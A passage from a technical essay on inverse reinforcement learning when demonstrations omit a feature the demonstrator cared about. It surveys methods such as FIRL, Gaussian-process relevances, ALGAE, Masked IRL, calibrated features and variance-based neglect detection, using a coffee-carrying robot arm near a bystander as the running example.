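The perturbation sizes in the tumour simulator are harder to interpret. They rise from 0.54 to 1.65, which Benac and colleagues attribute to increasing missingness. But the second version does not simply remove variables from the first, because it includes the quiescent tissue that the first leaves out. A safer conclusion is that the perturbation grows as the recorded variables predict treatment less well. The intensive care results support this, because adding weak predictors to the time barely changed the size,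 while adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half.

#### The accuracies are in-sample

The algorithm chooses each trajectory's perturbation using the expert's actions, and accuracy then measures how many of those same actions it matches. Benac and colleagues describe no held-out test. They ran each experiment on one set of demonstrations and give no error bars, on the grounds that the method is descriptive.

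This matters most in intensive care. The dataset has about 100,000 decisions from 1,684 stays, an average of 59 per stay. With 30 centres and four possible treatments, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers. The penalty and the smoothness of the adjustments constrain these numbers, but fitting them could probably still reproduce many treatments that the doctors chose for no particular reason. The final accuracy is about 90% whether the record contains 15 variables or only the time, so it is weak evidence of what the doctors knew. Benac and colleagues compare it favourably with the 50–60% that the strongest earlier methods achieved on the task, but their method has an obvious advantage because it fits a perturbation to each stay.

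A better test would fit the perturbation to the first half of a stay and use it to predict the second half. If the doctors were responding to something lasting, such as a patient's frailty, their early decisions should help predict their later ones, while independent slips would not. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret, because hidden information can also change. In the navigation task with a separate bit for each fork, for example, the first turn doesn't help predict the second.

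#### What a careless expert would look like

Benac and colleagues did not test the method on careless experts, but the hospital example shows what would happen. The doctors at the second hospital choose A by accident, but their recorded data are the same as those from the first. The average perturbation is therefore also 0.72, even though no missing feature explains their choices.

The same is true of the navigation tasks. An agent could toss a coin at each fork and follow the result until the next one. If the hidden bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, its recordings would look exactly like those of an expert who reads a separate hidden sign at each fork. The method would again return a size of about 2.7 and four tidy groups. Finding four kinds of behaviour therefore doesn't establish that the demonstrator had a reason for the variation.

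Benac and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, describing the result as the least missing information required if the experts act optimally. Without that assumption, the result measures unexplained behaviour, which could come from a missing feature, mistakes or differences between people.

### Are the experts nearly optimal?

Written cases help to test the assumption, because everyone works from information on the page. In *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management*, 498 respondents completed six cases; 134 started vasopressors in all six and three started them in none. The amount of fluid that patients had already received strongly affected the answers, so some of the spread comes from differences between the cases. But among patients who had received one litre, respondents prescribed more fluid about 82.5% of the time, after statistical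 adjustment. Unrecorded symptoms are unlikely to explain the remaining spread.

Demonstrators can disagree without being careless. In the survey reported in *Current use of vasopressors in septic shock*, 68% of respondents preferred to aim for a target blood pressure, while 21% preferred to go by signs of organ function. According to the paper's discussion, such differences may arise because doctors interpret the evidence differently or because they adapt treatment to different patients. Minimum-perturbation IRL assigns every doctor the same reward, so it has to attribute a difference of opinion to missing information about the patient.

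One check is to add the doctor's identity to the record and fit the model again. If the perturbations shrink, some of what looked like a missing feature was probably a difference between doctors, but it could also be that the doctors treat different kinds of patients. *Hospital and Clinician Practice Variation in Cardiac Surgery* attributes 11.7% of the variation in how long patients received vasopressors to differences between clinicians and 44.5% to differences between hospitals. These figures do not adjust for differences in the patients, which may explain part of the variation.

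This particular explanation doesn't apply to a robot with one teacher, but carelessness is still a possible explanation. It is less plausible to assume expertise in someone guiding a heavy arm for the first time than in an intensive care doctor. That assumption is most reasonable for people who know the task well and can control the equipment precisely.

### When somebody knows what was hidden

When an engineer already knows which quantity the equipment failed to record, averaging over its possible values is more useful than measuring how much is missing. Bogert, Lin and colleagues did this in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (2016) for people sorting balls that stood in for ripe and ordinary fruit. Cameras and motion sensors recorded which bin each ball went into, but not how hard the person gripped it. The soft clay balls needed a gentle grip.

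Their algorithm uses the current weights to estimate the probability of each hidden value in each demonstration, then uses those probabilities to average the feature counts over the hidden values. It fits new weights to the averages and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. Because it can converge to a poor solution, they run it from several starting points.

The algorithm needs some evidence of the hidden quantity. Suppose a bystander is equally likely to sit on the left or the right, and the starting weights make a demonstrator four times as likely to pass on the empty side as on the bystander's side. A path on the left then implies an 80% chance that the bystander was on the right. Weighted by these probabilities, 80% of paths avoid the bystander, so the next fit returns the starting weights. Starting weights that favoured approaching the bystander would also be returned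 unchanged.

In the sorting task, the trace was how long each pickup took, because people take longer on average to pick something up gently. Using this timing, the robot learned to sort the balls and handle the soft ones gently. A demonstrator might similarly slow the arm when passing a person, so an engineer would have a reason to keep the timestamps.

### Using outcomes

Later outcomes can show whether an odd decision contained information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examined whether doctors used information beyond the nine recorded characteristics in a standard risk score when deciding which patients to admit. The study covered 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut.

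If two patients have identical recorded characteristics but only one turns out to need hospital care, doctors who admit just one of them and have no other information are as likely to admit the wrong patient as the right one. The test pairs similar patients, swaps the two decisions in each pair with probability one half, counts the errors and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real decisions almost always produce fewer errors than the shuffled ones, the doctors knew something that was not in the record.

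Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Yet the doctors' decisions were correct only 55% of the time, compared with 79% for a rule that admitted everyone who scored above 7. Much of that gap was probably due to deliberate caution, since the doctors admitted 99% of the patients who needed it and the rule admitted only 73%. Still, a person can have valuable information that the model lacks and make decisions that look worse than the model's, so an engineer who finds evidence of mistakes should keep looking for a missing feature.

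The test assumes that decisions don't change the outcome, which Alur and colleagues list as a limitation. Near misses therefore can't serve as the outcome in the coffee task, because the arm's path helps cause them. The engineer could instead photograph the room during each demonstration and test whether the path predicts where the bystander sat. If five matched pairs all point the same way, the chance that random swaps would do as well is 1 in 32. But most pairs are uninformative. In the hospital data, only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, so ten demonstrations will be enough only if someone deliberately varies the bystander's seat.

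Proving that someone made a mistake requires stronger assumptions. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) considers judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If every characteristic of a defendant can affect a judge's preferences, some combination of preferences and private information will explain any pattern of decisions. The same is true if the analyst assumes nothing about how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

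Rambachan therefore assumes that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, affect only a judge's prediction and not the judge's goals. Cases in New York City reach judges almost at random, which lets him calculate an upper limit on how often detained defendants would have missed court if released. A judge has made a systematic mistake if, among defendants who are alike in everything that might affect the judge's goals, a group the judge released missed court more often than the upper limit for those detained. By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013.

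Few people teaching a robot will have data like these. If an engineer has only the recordings, and they fit both explanations equally well, they don't change the probability that a feature is missing. The decision then depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly dismissing a demonstration as careless would be 50 times as bad as searching unnecessarily for a missing feature. The search is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a missing feature is above about 2%. When a robot is carrying hot coffee near a bystander, it makes sense to look for a missing feature before blaming the demonstrator.

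## Drawing up the list of candidate features

A low β or a large perturbation shows that something is missing, but not what. The engineer then needs a list of quantities that the demonstrator might have been watching and that a program can compute from the recording, or could compute with an added sensor. Ranking methods and follow-up questions only select from this list, so a feature left off it is hard to recover later.

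An engineer can combine simple measurements, search the raw recording, borrow from people who have done similar tasks, or ask a language model. (The demonstrator can also teach a feature directly, at some cost in time.)

### Building features out of simple parts

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) start with a large collection of simple components and join the useful ones with "and". In the coffee task, the components might include "the cup is full" and "the cup is within 30 cm of the laptop". Only the conjunction of the two describes the demonstrator's worry.

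Their algorithm, FIRL, begins with no features at all and repeats two steps:

1. It finds a reward that makes the demonstrated actions optimal. Many rewards do this, so it picks the one closest to a weighted sum of the current features, by solving a quadratic program (a standard kind of optimisation problem).
2. It fits a regression tree to that reward. The tree splits the states by one component at a time until the states in each leaf have similar rewards. The components on the way to a leaf form a conjunction, and these conjunctions become the new features.

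Each round refines the features where the reward still varies within a leaf and merges them where the distinction turned out to be unnecessary.

The tests of FIRL used a simulated highway with four speeds. A "lawful" driver went fast but not in the right lane, and an "outlaw" went fast except near police cars. FIRL's version of the lawful driver chose a different action from the expert 22.9% of the time, compared with 27.0% for a linear method called maximum margin planning and 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The methods differed more in driving style than in these percentages. The expert's average speed was 2.41 and FIRL's was 2.31, but both linear methods averaged less than 1.1 because the many irrelevant components overwhelmed them.

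A fourth method, MMPBoost, builds new features by training classifiers to separate the expert's path from the best path under the current reward. When Levine and colleagues started it with a relevant speed feature, its lawful driver had an average speed of 2.41, the same as the expert's. But it sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing the lawful expert avoided, and an engineer who checked only the average speed would have missed this. Levine and colleagues suggest that comparing just two paths is too narrow, whereas FIRL considers the reward across all states.

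FIRL assumes that the expert is optimal, so its features have to account for every accidental error. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) proposes a probabilistic method that also builds conjunctions from predefined components. Neither method can go beyond its components, so if none of them refers to the bystander, it can at best find a combination that happens to correlate with where the bystander sat.

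### Relevance scales from a Gaussian process

Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped the assumption of an optimal expert in 2011. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two points depend on each other. Here the function is the reward, and the kernel is

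k(x, x′) = v · exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

where x and x′ are the feature values in two states, v is the overall variance, and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i.

Suppose two states differ only in distance to the person, which is 0.2 in one and 0.9 in the other. If that feature's relevance is 0, the correlation between the two states' rewards is 1, so the rewards must be equal. If its relevance is 20, the correlation is exp(−4.9), or about 0.007, and the rewards can differ freely.

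The algorithm fits the rewards and the relevances together. It looks for values that make the demonstrations probable under the noisily rational model. At the same time, the Gaussian process favours simple functions, and a penalty of Σ log(λᵢ + 1) pushes each relevance towards zero. The relevances that remain large show which inputs the reward depends on.

A high relevance doesn't indicate whether the demonstrator wants more of the feature or less, so the engineer also has to plot the reward. Relevance also depends on units. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres divides its λ by 10,000. If the bystander never moved, the demonstrations provide little evidence to offset the penalty, so a low relevance may mean only that nobody tested the feature.

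Levine and colleagues tried the method on a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects. The reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere, so no weighted sum of distances could express it. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the method consistently learned a reward that worked as well as the true one. With 32 demonstrations, it still did so when they increased the number of colours to 12, nearly all of them irrelevant. FIRL did worse on the same noisy demonstrations, learning a reward that was too complicated and made the expert's mistakes optimal.

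They chose these tests to be hard for linear methods, and they expect ordinary maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when somebody already knows the right features. The search can also settle on a poor solution, so it's worth running the search from several starting points to check that the relevances agree.

### Learning from the raw state

Deep IRL needs no list because it gives a neural network every number in the recording, but the network has to learn to compute the distance between the cup and the bystander from their coordinates. If the bystander kept the same seat throughout ten demonstrations, the rule "keep the cup to the right of this line" fits the demonstrations as well as a rule based on distance.

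In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a baseline that learned the reward directly from the state in a version of the coffee task where 97 numbers describe each instant. They scored the resulting trajectories from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). When they moved the goal, the baseline scored between 0.35 and 0.40 for four preferences, and randomly chosen trajectories scored between 0.36 and 0.39, so the baseline had learned essentially nothing that carried over to the new goal.

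Other people's behaviour can make up for some of the missing data. Dennler (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, learned features from what 25 people tried out while designing signals for a small robot called Kuri. In a study with 42 other people, these features beat ones learned without human guidance on four measures, including completeness and explainability. However, the features could reflect only what the first group had reason to explore, which might not have included the effect on a bystander.

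### Asking a language model to explain the difference

Large language models have absorbed a great deal of text about what people care about, including hot drinks. Peng and colleagues' method, ALGAE, uses a language model to suggest features and IRL to weigh them:

1. It starts with one feature, distance to the goal, and fits the weights to the demonstrations.
2. It plans the best trajectory for the fitted reward.
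3. It gives the language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) a demonstration, the planned trajectory, a description of the scene and the list of known features. The prompt asks for a single new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
4. The language model writes code to compute that feature, and the method adds it to the list and fits the weights again.

The loop ends when the planned trajectory is close enough to the demonstration. Showing the language model a trajectory rather than the reward weights is sensible, because a path that goes straight past the bystander is much easier to interpret than a list of numbers.

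The table gives the scores for the coffee arm after the goal moved, when one preference was missing from the starting list.

| Missing preference | ALGAE | Language model lists features from the task description | Language model writes the whole reward | Raw state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Cup tilt | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
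| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

In the last row, distance to the person, a language model that wrote the whole reward without a contrasting pair of trajectories did as well as ALGAE, although Peng and colleagues describe ALGAE as better than the alternatives on every feature. The two methods also tied, at 0.53, when the person moved instead of the goal. With only three random seeds and standard errors of up to 0.17, small differences mean little.

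ALGAE had a clearer advantage on a real four-legged robot with an arm, which learned from three demonstrations per task. The language model used alone wrote rewards that depended on the position of every object in the cluttered room.

The experiments don't show whether ALGAE can detect when its list is complete. The stopping test compared trajectories using the true features, including the missing one, which nobody has in a real kitchen. Peng and colleagues suggest having a person judge the trajectory instead. Their prompt for the arm also made the guessing easier by naming only a human, a laptop and a tabletop and instructing the language model to base its answer on visible objects. That instruction discourages nonsense, but it steers the language model away from concerns such as noise or how full the cup is. They point out that the method works only when the language model's expectations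 match what the person wants.

Long tables of coordinates are an awkward input for a language model. *GRACE* (2025), which uses language models to write rewards as code, summarizes them first in its simulated movement tasks. For each number in the state, a program computes statistics comparing expert and non-expert trajectories, including the difference between their averages in standard deviations. An engineer could do the same with the coffee demonstrations and show the language model the quantities that differ most.

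### Using an instruction to rule features out

Demonstrators often give spoken instructions too, such as "stay away from the laptop". Masked IRL (Hwang et al.) uses these instructions to identify features the reward does not need to depend on.

A language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, then returns a mask m, a list with a 1 for each relevant number in the state and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For "stay away from the laptop", the 1s should cover the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The reward r(s | ℓ) is a neural network that takes the state s and the instruction ℓ, so one network can serve many preferences. Training adds a penalty whenever an irrelevant number affects the reward:

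L_mask = E Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

The sums run over the states in a demonstration and the numbers in each state. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is a copy of s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number, and E is the average over the training data. The full objective is

J = L_IRL + αL_mask,

where L_IRL is the usual maximum entropy loss and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the mask marks the bystander's position as irrelevant. If adding noise to one of the bystander's coordinates changes the reward from 5.0 to 4.7, the penalty grows by 0.3. Changing the laptop's position adds no penalty. Over many updates, the reward stops depending on the bystander's position but still depends on the laptop's.

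A simpler option is to set the numbers marked irrelevant to zero before the network sees them. But then a mistake in the mask destroys information, while under the penalty the network can still learn from the demonstrations to use a wrongly masked input. This difference showed up in the experiments with masks from a language model, where zeroing the inputs performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, but Masked IRL still beat a network that had the instruction but no mask.

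#### How much data it saves

Hwang's team generated 1,000 trajectories in simulation from 20 arrangements of objects, with 10 pairs of start and goal positions for each arrangement and 5 noisy paths for each pair. They trained the network on 40 simulated preferences, fine-tuned it on 30 new ones, and measured how often it picked the better of two unseen trajectories. Masked IRL generalised well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. Zeroing the inputs required up to 33% more data to match it, and the network without masks required 4.7 times as much on average.

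The figure of five demonstrations applies to a network that has already learned from other preferences. In the main comparison, the network trained on 400 demonstrations, ten for each of 40 preferences, before it was given a new one. For the tests on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers measured regret in these tests, which is the true reward lost by using the learned reward to choose a trajectory. Compared with the network without masks, Masked IRL had 44.8% lower regret with the language model's masks and 59.4% lower regret with correct masks.

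#### What the masks leave out

People also give vague instructions, such as "stay away" or just "table". To clarify them, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and writes out what the person probably meant. Hwang and colleagues then checked the precision and recall of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask includes.

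| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by the language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Recall matters more than precision for a missing feature, because a mask that includes too much wastes some data, but one that leaves out the bystander trains the reward to ignore the bystander. Recall fell slightly with clarification, although the researchers describe clarification as improving every measure. The drop was small enough to be chance, but masks based on clarified instructions still left out about 12% of what mattered.

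The clarified instructions included the correct meaning 76.4% of the time. The prompt asked for every plausible meaning, but the language model returned an average of only 1.12. To train the reward, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which they could identify only because they already knew the correct meanings. Clarification still seems worthwhile, because Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the unmasked network with vague instructions.

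The perfect recall for clear instructions may not carry over to real demonstrators, because the simulated people cared only about what their instructions described. A real demonstrator might say "stay away from the laptop" and also steer around the bystander without mentioning it. The mask would then mark the bystander as irrelevant, and the penalty would work against the evidence in the demonstrations. An engineer looking for a missing feature should read a 0 in the mask as "not mentioned" and keep that quantity on the list.

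### When a feature's importance depends on context

Sometimes the list omits a circumstance that changes how much a listed feature matters. Suppose a demonstrator gives the laptop distance a weight of 2 when the cup is full and 0 when it is empty. Two routes differ by 1 in laptop distance, and β is 1. The demonstrator takes the route farther from the laptop 88% of the time with a full cup and 50% of the time with an empty one. If half the demonstrations use each cup, the demonstrator takes the farther route 69% of the time overall, and IRL infers a weight of 0.8, which is too low for a full cup and too high for an empty one.

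The reward needs a feature that combines cup fullness and distance, much like one of FIRL's conjunctions. Adding "cup fullness" to the list as a separate feature wouldn't help, because the cup is equally full on both routes and the feature cancels out of the choice probabilities.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, learn such combinations as calibrated features. For each ordinary feature φᵢ, a small neural network computes an adjusted value

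φ′ᵢ(s) = gᵢ(φᵢ(s), s),

which can depend on anything else in the state. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted values. If the cup is empty, a good calibration gives every laptop distance the same value, so the arm can go where it likes.

To train the network, a person looks at two states and picks the one in which the robot better respects a particular feature, or calls them equal. An empty cup near the laptop might beat a full cup at the same distance. The method assumes that people pick state 1 over state 2 with probability

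exp(φ′ᵢ(s₁)) / [exp(φ′ᵢ(s₁)) + exp(φ′ᵢ(s₂))].

The person judges one feature at a time, so the answers don't measure how much the laptop matters relative to the bystander. The weights come from a second set of questions about which state the person prefers overall. The engineer can therefore reuse a calibrated feature when the weights change.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated people in three tabletop tasks, where the context was the heat of a stove and the weight, fullness or sharpness of what the arm carried. They compared their method with networks that learned a shared representation from many preferences. When one feature depended on context, their method used 100 questions about that feature and 5 to 10 about overall preferences, and the rewards it learned were up to 15% more accurate than those from the best alternative. The alternatives needed ten times as many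 preference questions to catch up. The advantage shrank when all three features depended on context. In the test with one such feature, the researchers also assumed that the person already knew which feature it was, but someone trying to identify a missing feature may not know that.

Twelve people then taught the system how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from a stove. They rated the calibrated features above the uncalibrated ones, with little improvement between 50 and 100 questions. Only 6 of the 12 shared the most common pattern for distance to a person, and 7 did for the stove. A language model that always proposed the typical preference would have been wrong about roughly half of these people.

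Somebody has to supply the ordinary features before the method can work. It can find that fullness changes how much distance to the laptop matters, but it can't add a missing feature such as distance to the bystander.

### How often language models miss what a person cares about

The closest tests come from household planning and legal work rather than robot arms. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 290 preferences about everyday tasks, such as washing fruit before eating it. Each test gives the model three unlabelled demonstrations and a new, incomplete instruction. The error is the number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to make the model's plan match the correct one.

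For preferences about where things go and how to handle them, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.07 errors when it planned directly from the demonstrations. The average fell to 2.41 when it was asked to state the preference in words before planning, and to 0.14 when it was given the correct preference. Claude Opus 4.7 had similar results, with 6.72, 2.56 and 0.16. Both models received exact logs of the scenes and actions, so misperception didn't cause the errors. They could follow a preference almost perfectly when given it, but had trouble inferring it from the demonstrations.

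When Xu and colleagues removed the demonstrations, accuracy fell by more than a third. That is roughly how much a language model misses if it relies on general expectations about people. Newer models may well do better, but they can't infer from general knowledge which of two reasonable habits a particular person has.

It helps if the language model can ask the person questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models can generally uncover unstated preferences in conversation, with large differences between tasks. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework in which the language model questions the person when it is unsure which features their preference involves, though this doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong.

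#### Features that drop off the list

A language model may also propose the right feature, which is then cut when the list is shortened. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured this loss separately from the failure to propose a criterion at all. They had a language model propose criteria for judging legal reviews of company documents and compared these with lists written by senior professionals. On four test tasks, the full pool of proposals covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but coverage fell to 34.9% after an automatic ranking cut the pool to 60 proposals. Most of the missing criteria had therefore been proposed and then cut. A ranking that used the experts' lists kept the full 87.6% within the same limit.

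The automatic ranking was crude. A language model judged which criteria matched, with no human check. The ranking also favoured proposals that resembled many others in the pool, so it could fill the list with versions of one popular idea and discard a rare but important one. Still, an engineer could easily make the same mistake by asking a language model for features 20 times and keeping the most frequent answers.

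Karkehabadi and colleagues found that new ways of searching the documents added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more proposals in the same way added at most 1.5. For the coffee task, this suggests going through the scene object by object, then the recording number by number, then the demonstration moment by moment, instead of repeating one question. The resulting long list will need some trimming. *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests filtering by relevance with domain knowledge or a language model before looking at how features vary, but it's safer to set the rejected features aside than to delete them.

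### Comparing the sources

| Source | Data behind the reported results | Readability | What it can never propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions (FIRL) | Demonstrations from an optimal expert | High while the conjunctions are short | Anything outside its components |
| Gaussian process | 16 short demonstrations in a grid world | Relevances are easy to read, but the reward needs plotting | An input it did not receive |
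| Raw state | A small set was not enough for the coffee arm | Low | Anything the equipment did not record |
| Other people's exploration | 25 earlier users | Better than features learned without people | A concern that none of them explored |
| Language model with a contrasting trajectory (ALGAE) | 3 demonstrations per task on a real robot | High, since each feature has a description and code | A feature its code cannot compute from the state |
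| Language model with an instruction (Masked IRL) | 5 demonstrations per new preference, after training on 40 others | The mask is readable, but the reward is a network | Anything outside the recorded state |
| Calibrated features | 100 questions per feature, plus questions about preferences | High for the features, lower for the networks that adjust them | A new base feature |

When demonstrations are scarce, it is best to start with a language model, because it needs the least data and can generate candidates that nobody has computed yet. Its suggestions tend to reflect common concerns, so the engineer should also add a few candidates from the recording, including some that seem to make no sense.

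### A confident wrong answer

Suppose the demonstrator cares only about the bystander, who sits at the left end of the table in all ten demonstrations. The laptop is on the left in five of them and on the right in the other five. The demonstrator can carry the coffee along either side, and goes right nine times. The one trip on the left happens when the laptop is on the right.

The engineer's list has two candidates, distance to the laptop and distance to the table's left edge. Each predicts that the demonstrator will take the route it favours 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. The edge agrees with nine of the ten choices and the laptop with six. If both were equally likely at first, the odds in favour of the edge are now

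exp(2 × (9 − 6)) = exp(6) ≈ 403 to 1,

a probability of 99.8%. Another ten demonstrations with the same pattern would raise the odds to about 163,000 to 1.

The mistake can't be detected from the fit. The edge predicts 88% and the demonstrator's figure is 90%, so a test based on situational confidence would miss it. Adding "none of these" as a third candidate, with a 50% chance for each route, doesn't help either, because the edge is favored over it by 39 to 1.

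If we add distance to the person to the list, it and distance to the edge each have a probability of about 50%, because they favour exactly the same routes in these ten demonstrations. The demonstrations never contained any evidence for the edge over the person, so the 99.8% came from leaving the person off the list. If the person moves to the right end of the table, a planner that uses distance to the edge will carry the coffee straight past them.

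An engineer can catch such ties by computing every candidate on the recorded routes and grouping those that always favour the same route. But this works only for candidates on the list. A language model would almost certainly have suggested the bystander here, yet the demonstrator might have been avoiding the left end because the table wobbles there. If the list contained only the bystander and the laptop, the same ten demonstrations would favour the bystander by 403 to 1.

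## Reading variation across a handful of demonstrations

A feature can be on the candidate list and in the recording and still be badly taught because the demonstrator wasn't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu look for such features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations.

Methods that use variation across demonstrations assume that people hold steady whatever they are controlling. If ten coffee deliveries all pass the laptop at nearly the same distance but pass the bystander at anything from 10 to 80 cm, the demonstrator was probably paying attention to the laptop and not the bystander. The idea has a long history in research on human movement. According to the theory behind *A multi-joint model of quiet, upright stance*, someone reaching for an object controls the hand's position more strictly than the elbow's,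 so the hand's position varies less.

Robotics researchers have for years used variation across demonstrations to infer what matters to a demonstrator. *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations* (2017) uses low variability to infer which of several competing tasks a person put first, and *Shades of Success* (2026) describes later work that uses consistency to find the variables relevant to a task. Researchers usually conclude that a feature that varies widely doesn't matter much. Merker, Walker and Bobu conclude more cautiously that such a feature may matter a great deal to a demonstrator who neglected it.

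### A separate β for each feature

Situational confidence, the earlier method from Bobu and colleagues, uses one β for the whole feature list. Here every feature has its own:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where βᵢ is zero or more and measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect feature i.

In the earlier example of two paths across the table, the wide path gains 1.0 in distance to the person and loses 0.5 in distance to the laptop compared with the direct path. The demonstrator's weights for these features are 0.6 and 0.4. If β is 5 for both features, the log odds of the wide path are 5 × (0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 2, so the demonstrator takes it 88% of the time. If the demonstrator forgets about the person, β for that feature drops to zero. The log odds are then −5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −1, and the demonstrator takes the wide path only 27% of the time.

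A demonstrator who never forgets the bystander but gives them a weight of zero has the same log odds of −1, and so the same probability of 27%. The model depends only on the product βᵢwᵢ, which is zero in both cases, so no number of demonstrations will distinguish someone who needs a reminder about the bystander from someone who doesn't care about them.

Giving each feature its own coefficient also means that the demonstrations no longer determine the ratios between weights, as they do with a single β, but only the sign of each weight. For example, products of 3 for the person and 2 for the laptop could come from weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with equal attention to both, or from weights of 0.3 and 0.4 with twice as much attention to the person.

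Merker, Walker and Bobu therefore try to answer the easier question of whether the demonstrator consistently optimised a feature. If not, they call the feature underspecified, whatever the reason, and let the demonstrator say whether it matters.

Economists have seen how a yes-or-no classification like this can go wrong. In surveys where people choose between options with several attributes, they often seem to ignore some of the attributes. According to *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, the two main reasons are that the attribute may be irrelevant to them and that they may be simplifying a hard task. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) asked 404 health workers to choose between hypothetical jobs that differed in six ways. They first fitted a model in which each person either ignored an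 attribute or gave it the same weight as everyone else who considered it. That model estimated that 100% of the community health workers ignored salary. A second model, which also let the weights vary from person to person, fitted better and put the figure at 0%.

Salary is an awkward example, because people appeared to prefer a below-average salary to an average one, and the researchers suspect that some misread the question. But the estimated share of people ignoring an attribute also fell to zero for four others, from between 22% and 72%. Workload was the only attribute that many people still seemed to ignore, at 68%. The first model probably misclassified people with weak preferences as not paying attention, and a robot that sorts features into "attended" and "neglected" can make the same mistake.

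### From variances to a list of neglected features

The detection algorithm has four steps:

1. For each feature, compute its count in every demonstration, then the sample variance s² of those counts. This is the sum of squared differences from the average, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of demonstrations. Counts of 3, 4 and 5 have a sample variance of (1 + 0 + 1)/2 = 1.
2. Look up how probable that variance is in two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attend to the feature and one for demonstrators who neglect it.
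3. Score every subset H of the features, treating it as the hypothesis that the demonstrator neglected exactly those features: P(H | variances) ∝ P(H) × Πᵢ P(sᵢ² | i attended or neglected under H).
4. Return the subset with the highest score.

A variance means little without a reference to compare it with. A cup's height above the table may vary by only a few centimetres even if nobody is thinking about it, while its distance to the bystander may vary by half a metre between two careful deliveries that start from different places.

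To build the references, the researchers simulate one demonstrator for every subset of features. Each has a β of 80 for the features in the subset and zero for the rest, and produces 20 demonstrations. With four coffee features there are 16 demonstrators, and for any given feature, eight attend to it and eight neglect it. The researchers draw 10 demonstrations at random from a demonstrator's 20, compute the feature's variance, and repeat this 500 times. They then fit one chi-squared distribution to the variances from attentive demonstrators and another to those from inattentive ones.

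A chi-squared distribution describes the sum of squared, independent, normally distributed values. If the feature counts are normally distributed, their sample variance follows a rescaled chi-squared distribution exactly. The counts in the simulation are not normal, but the researchers found that their variances still had roughly this shape.

An engineer who copies the procedure should rebuild the references for the number of demonstrations available, because three demonstrations give much more erratic variances than ten. Simulating more than 20 demonstrations at a time would also help. Two random draws of 10 from the same 20 share five demonstrations on average, so 500 draws contain much less information than 500 independent sets would.

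### Nine to one, or 1.6 to one

Suppose a feature's counts are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 if the demonstrator attends to it and 4 if not. The ten demonstrations have a sample variance of 2.5. For a true variance of σ², the quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Dividing the probability of the observed s² under neglect by its probability under attention gives

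odds of neglect = (σ_A²/σ_N²)^((n−1)/2) × exp[ ((n−1)s²/2) × (1/σ_A² − 1/σ_N²) ],

where σ_A² is the variance under attention and σ_N² the variance under neglect. With σ_A² = 1 and σ_N² = 4, this simplifies to

odds of neglect = (1/2)^(n−1) × exp(0.375 (n − 1) s²).

For ten demonstrations, the first factor is 1/512 and the second is exp(8.44), or about 4,617, so the odds are about 9 to 1. For three demonstrations with the same sample variance, the factors are 1/4 and exp(1.875), or about 6.5, so the odds are only 1.6 to 1. Each further demonstration multiplies the odds by about 1.28 if the sample variance stays at 2.5.

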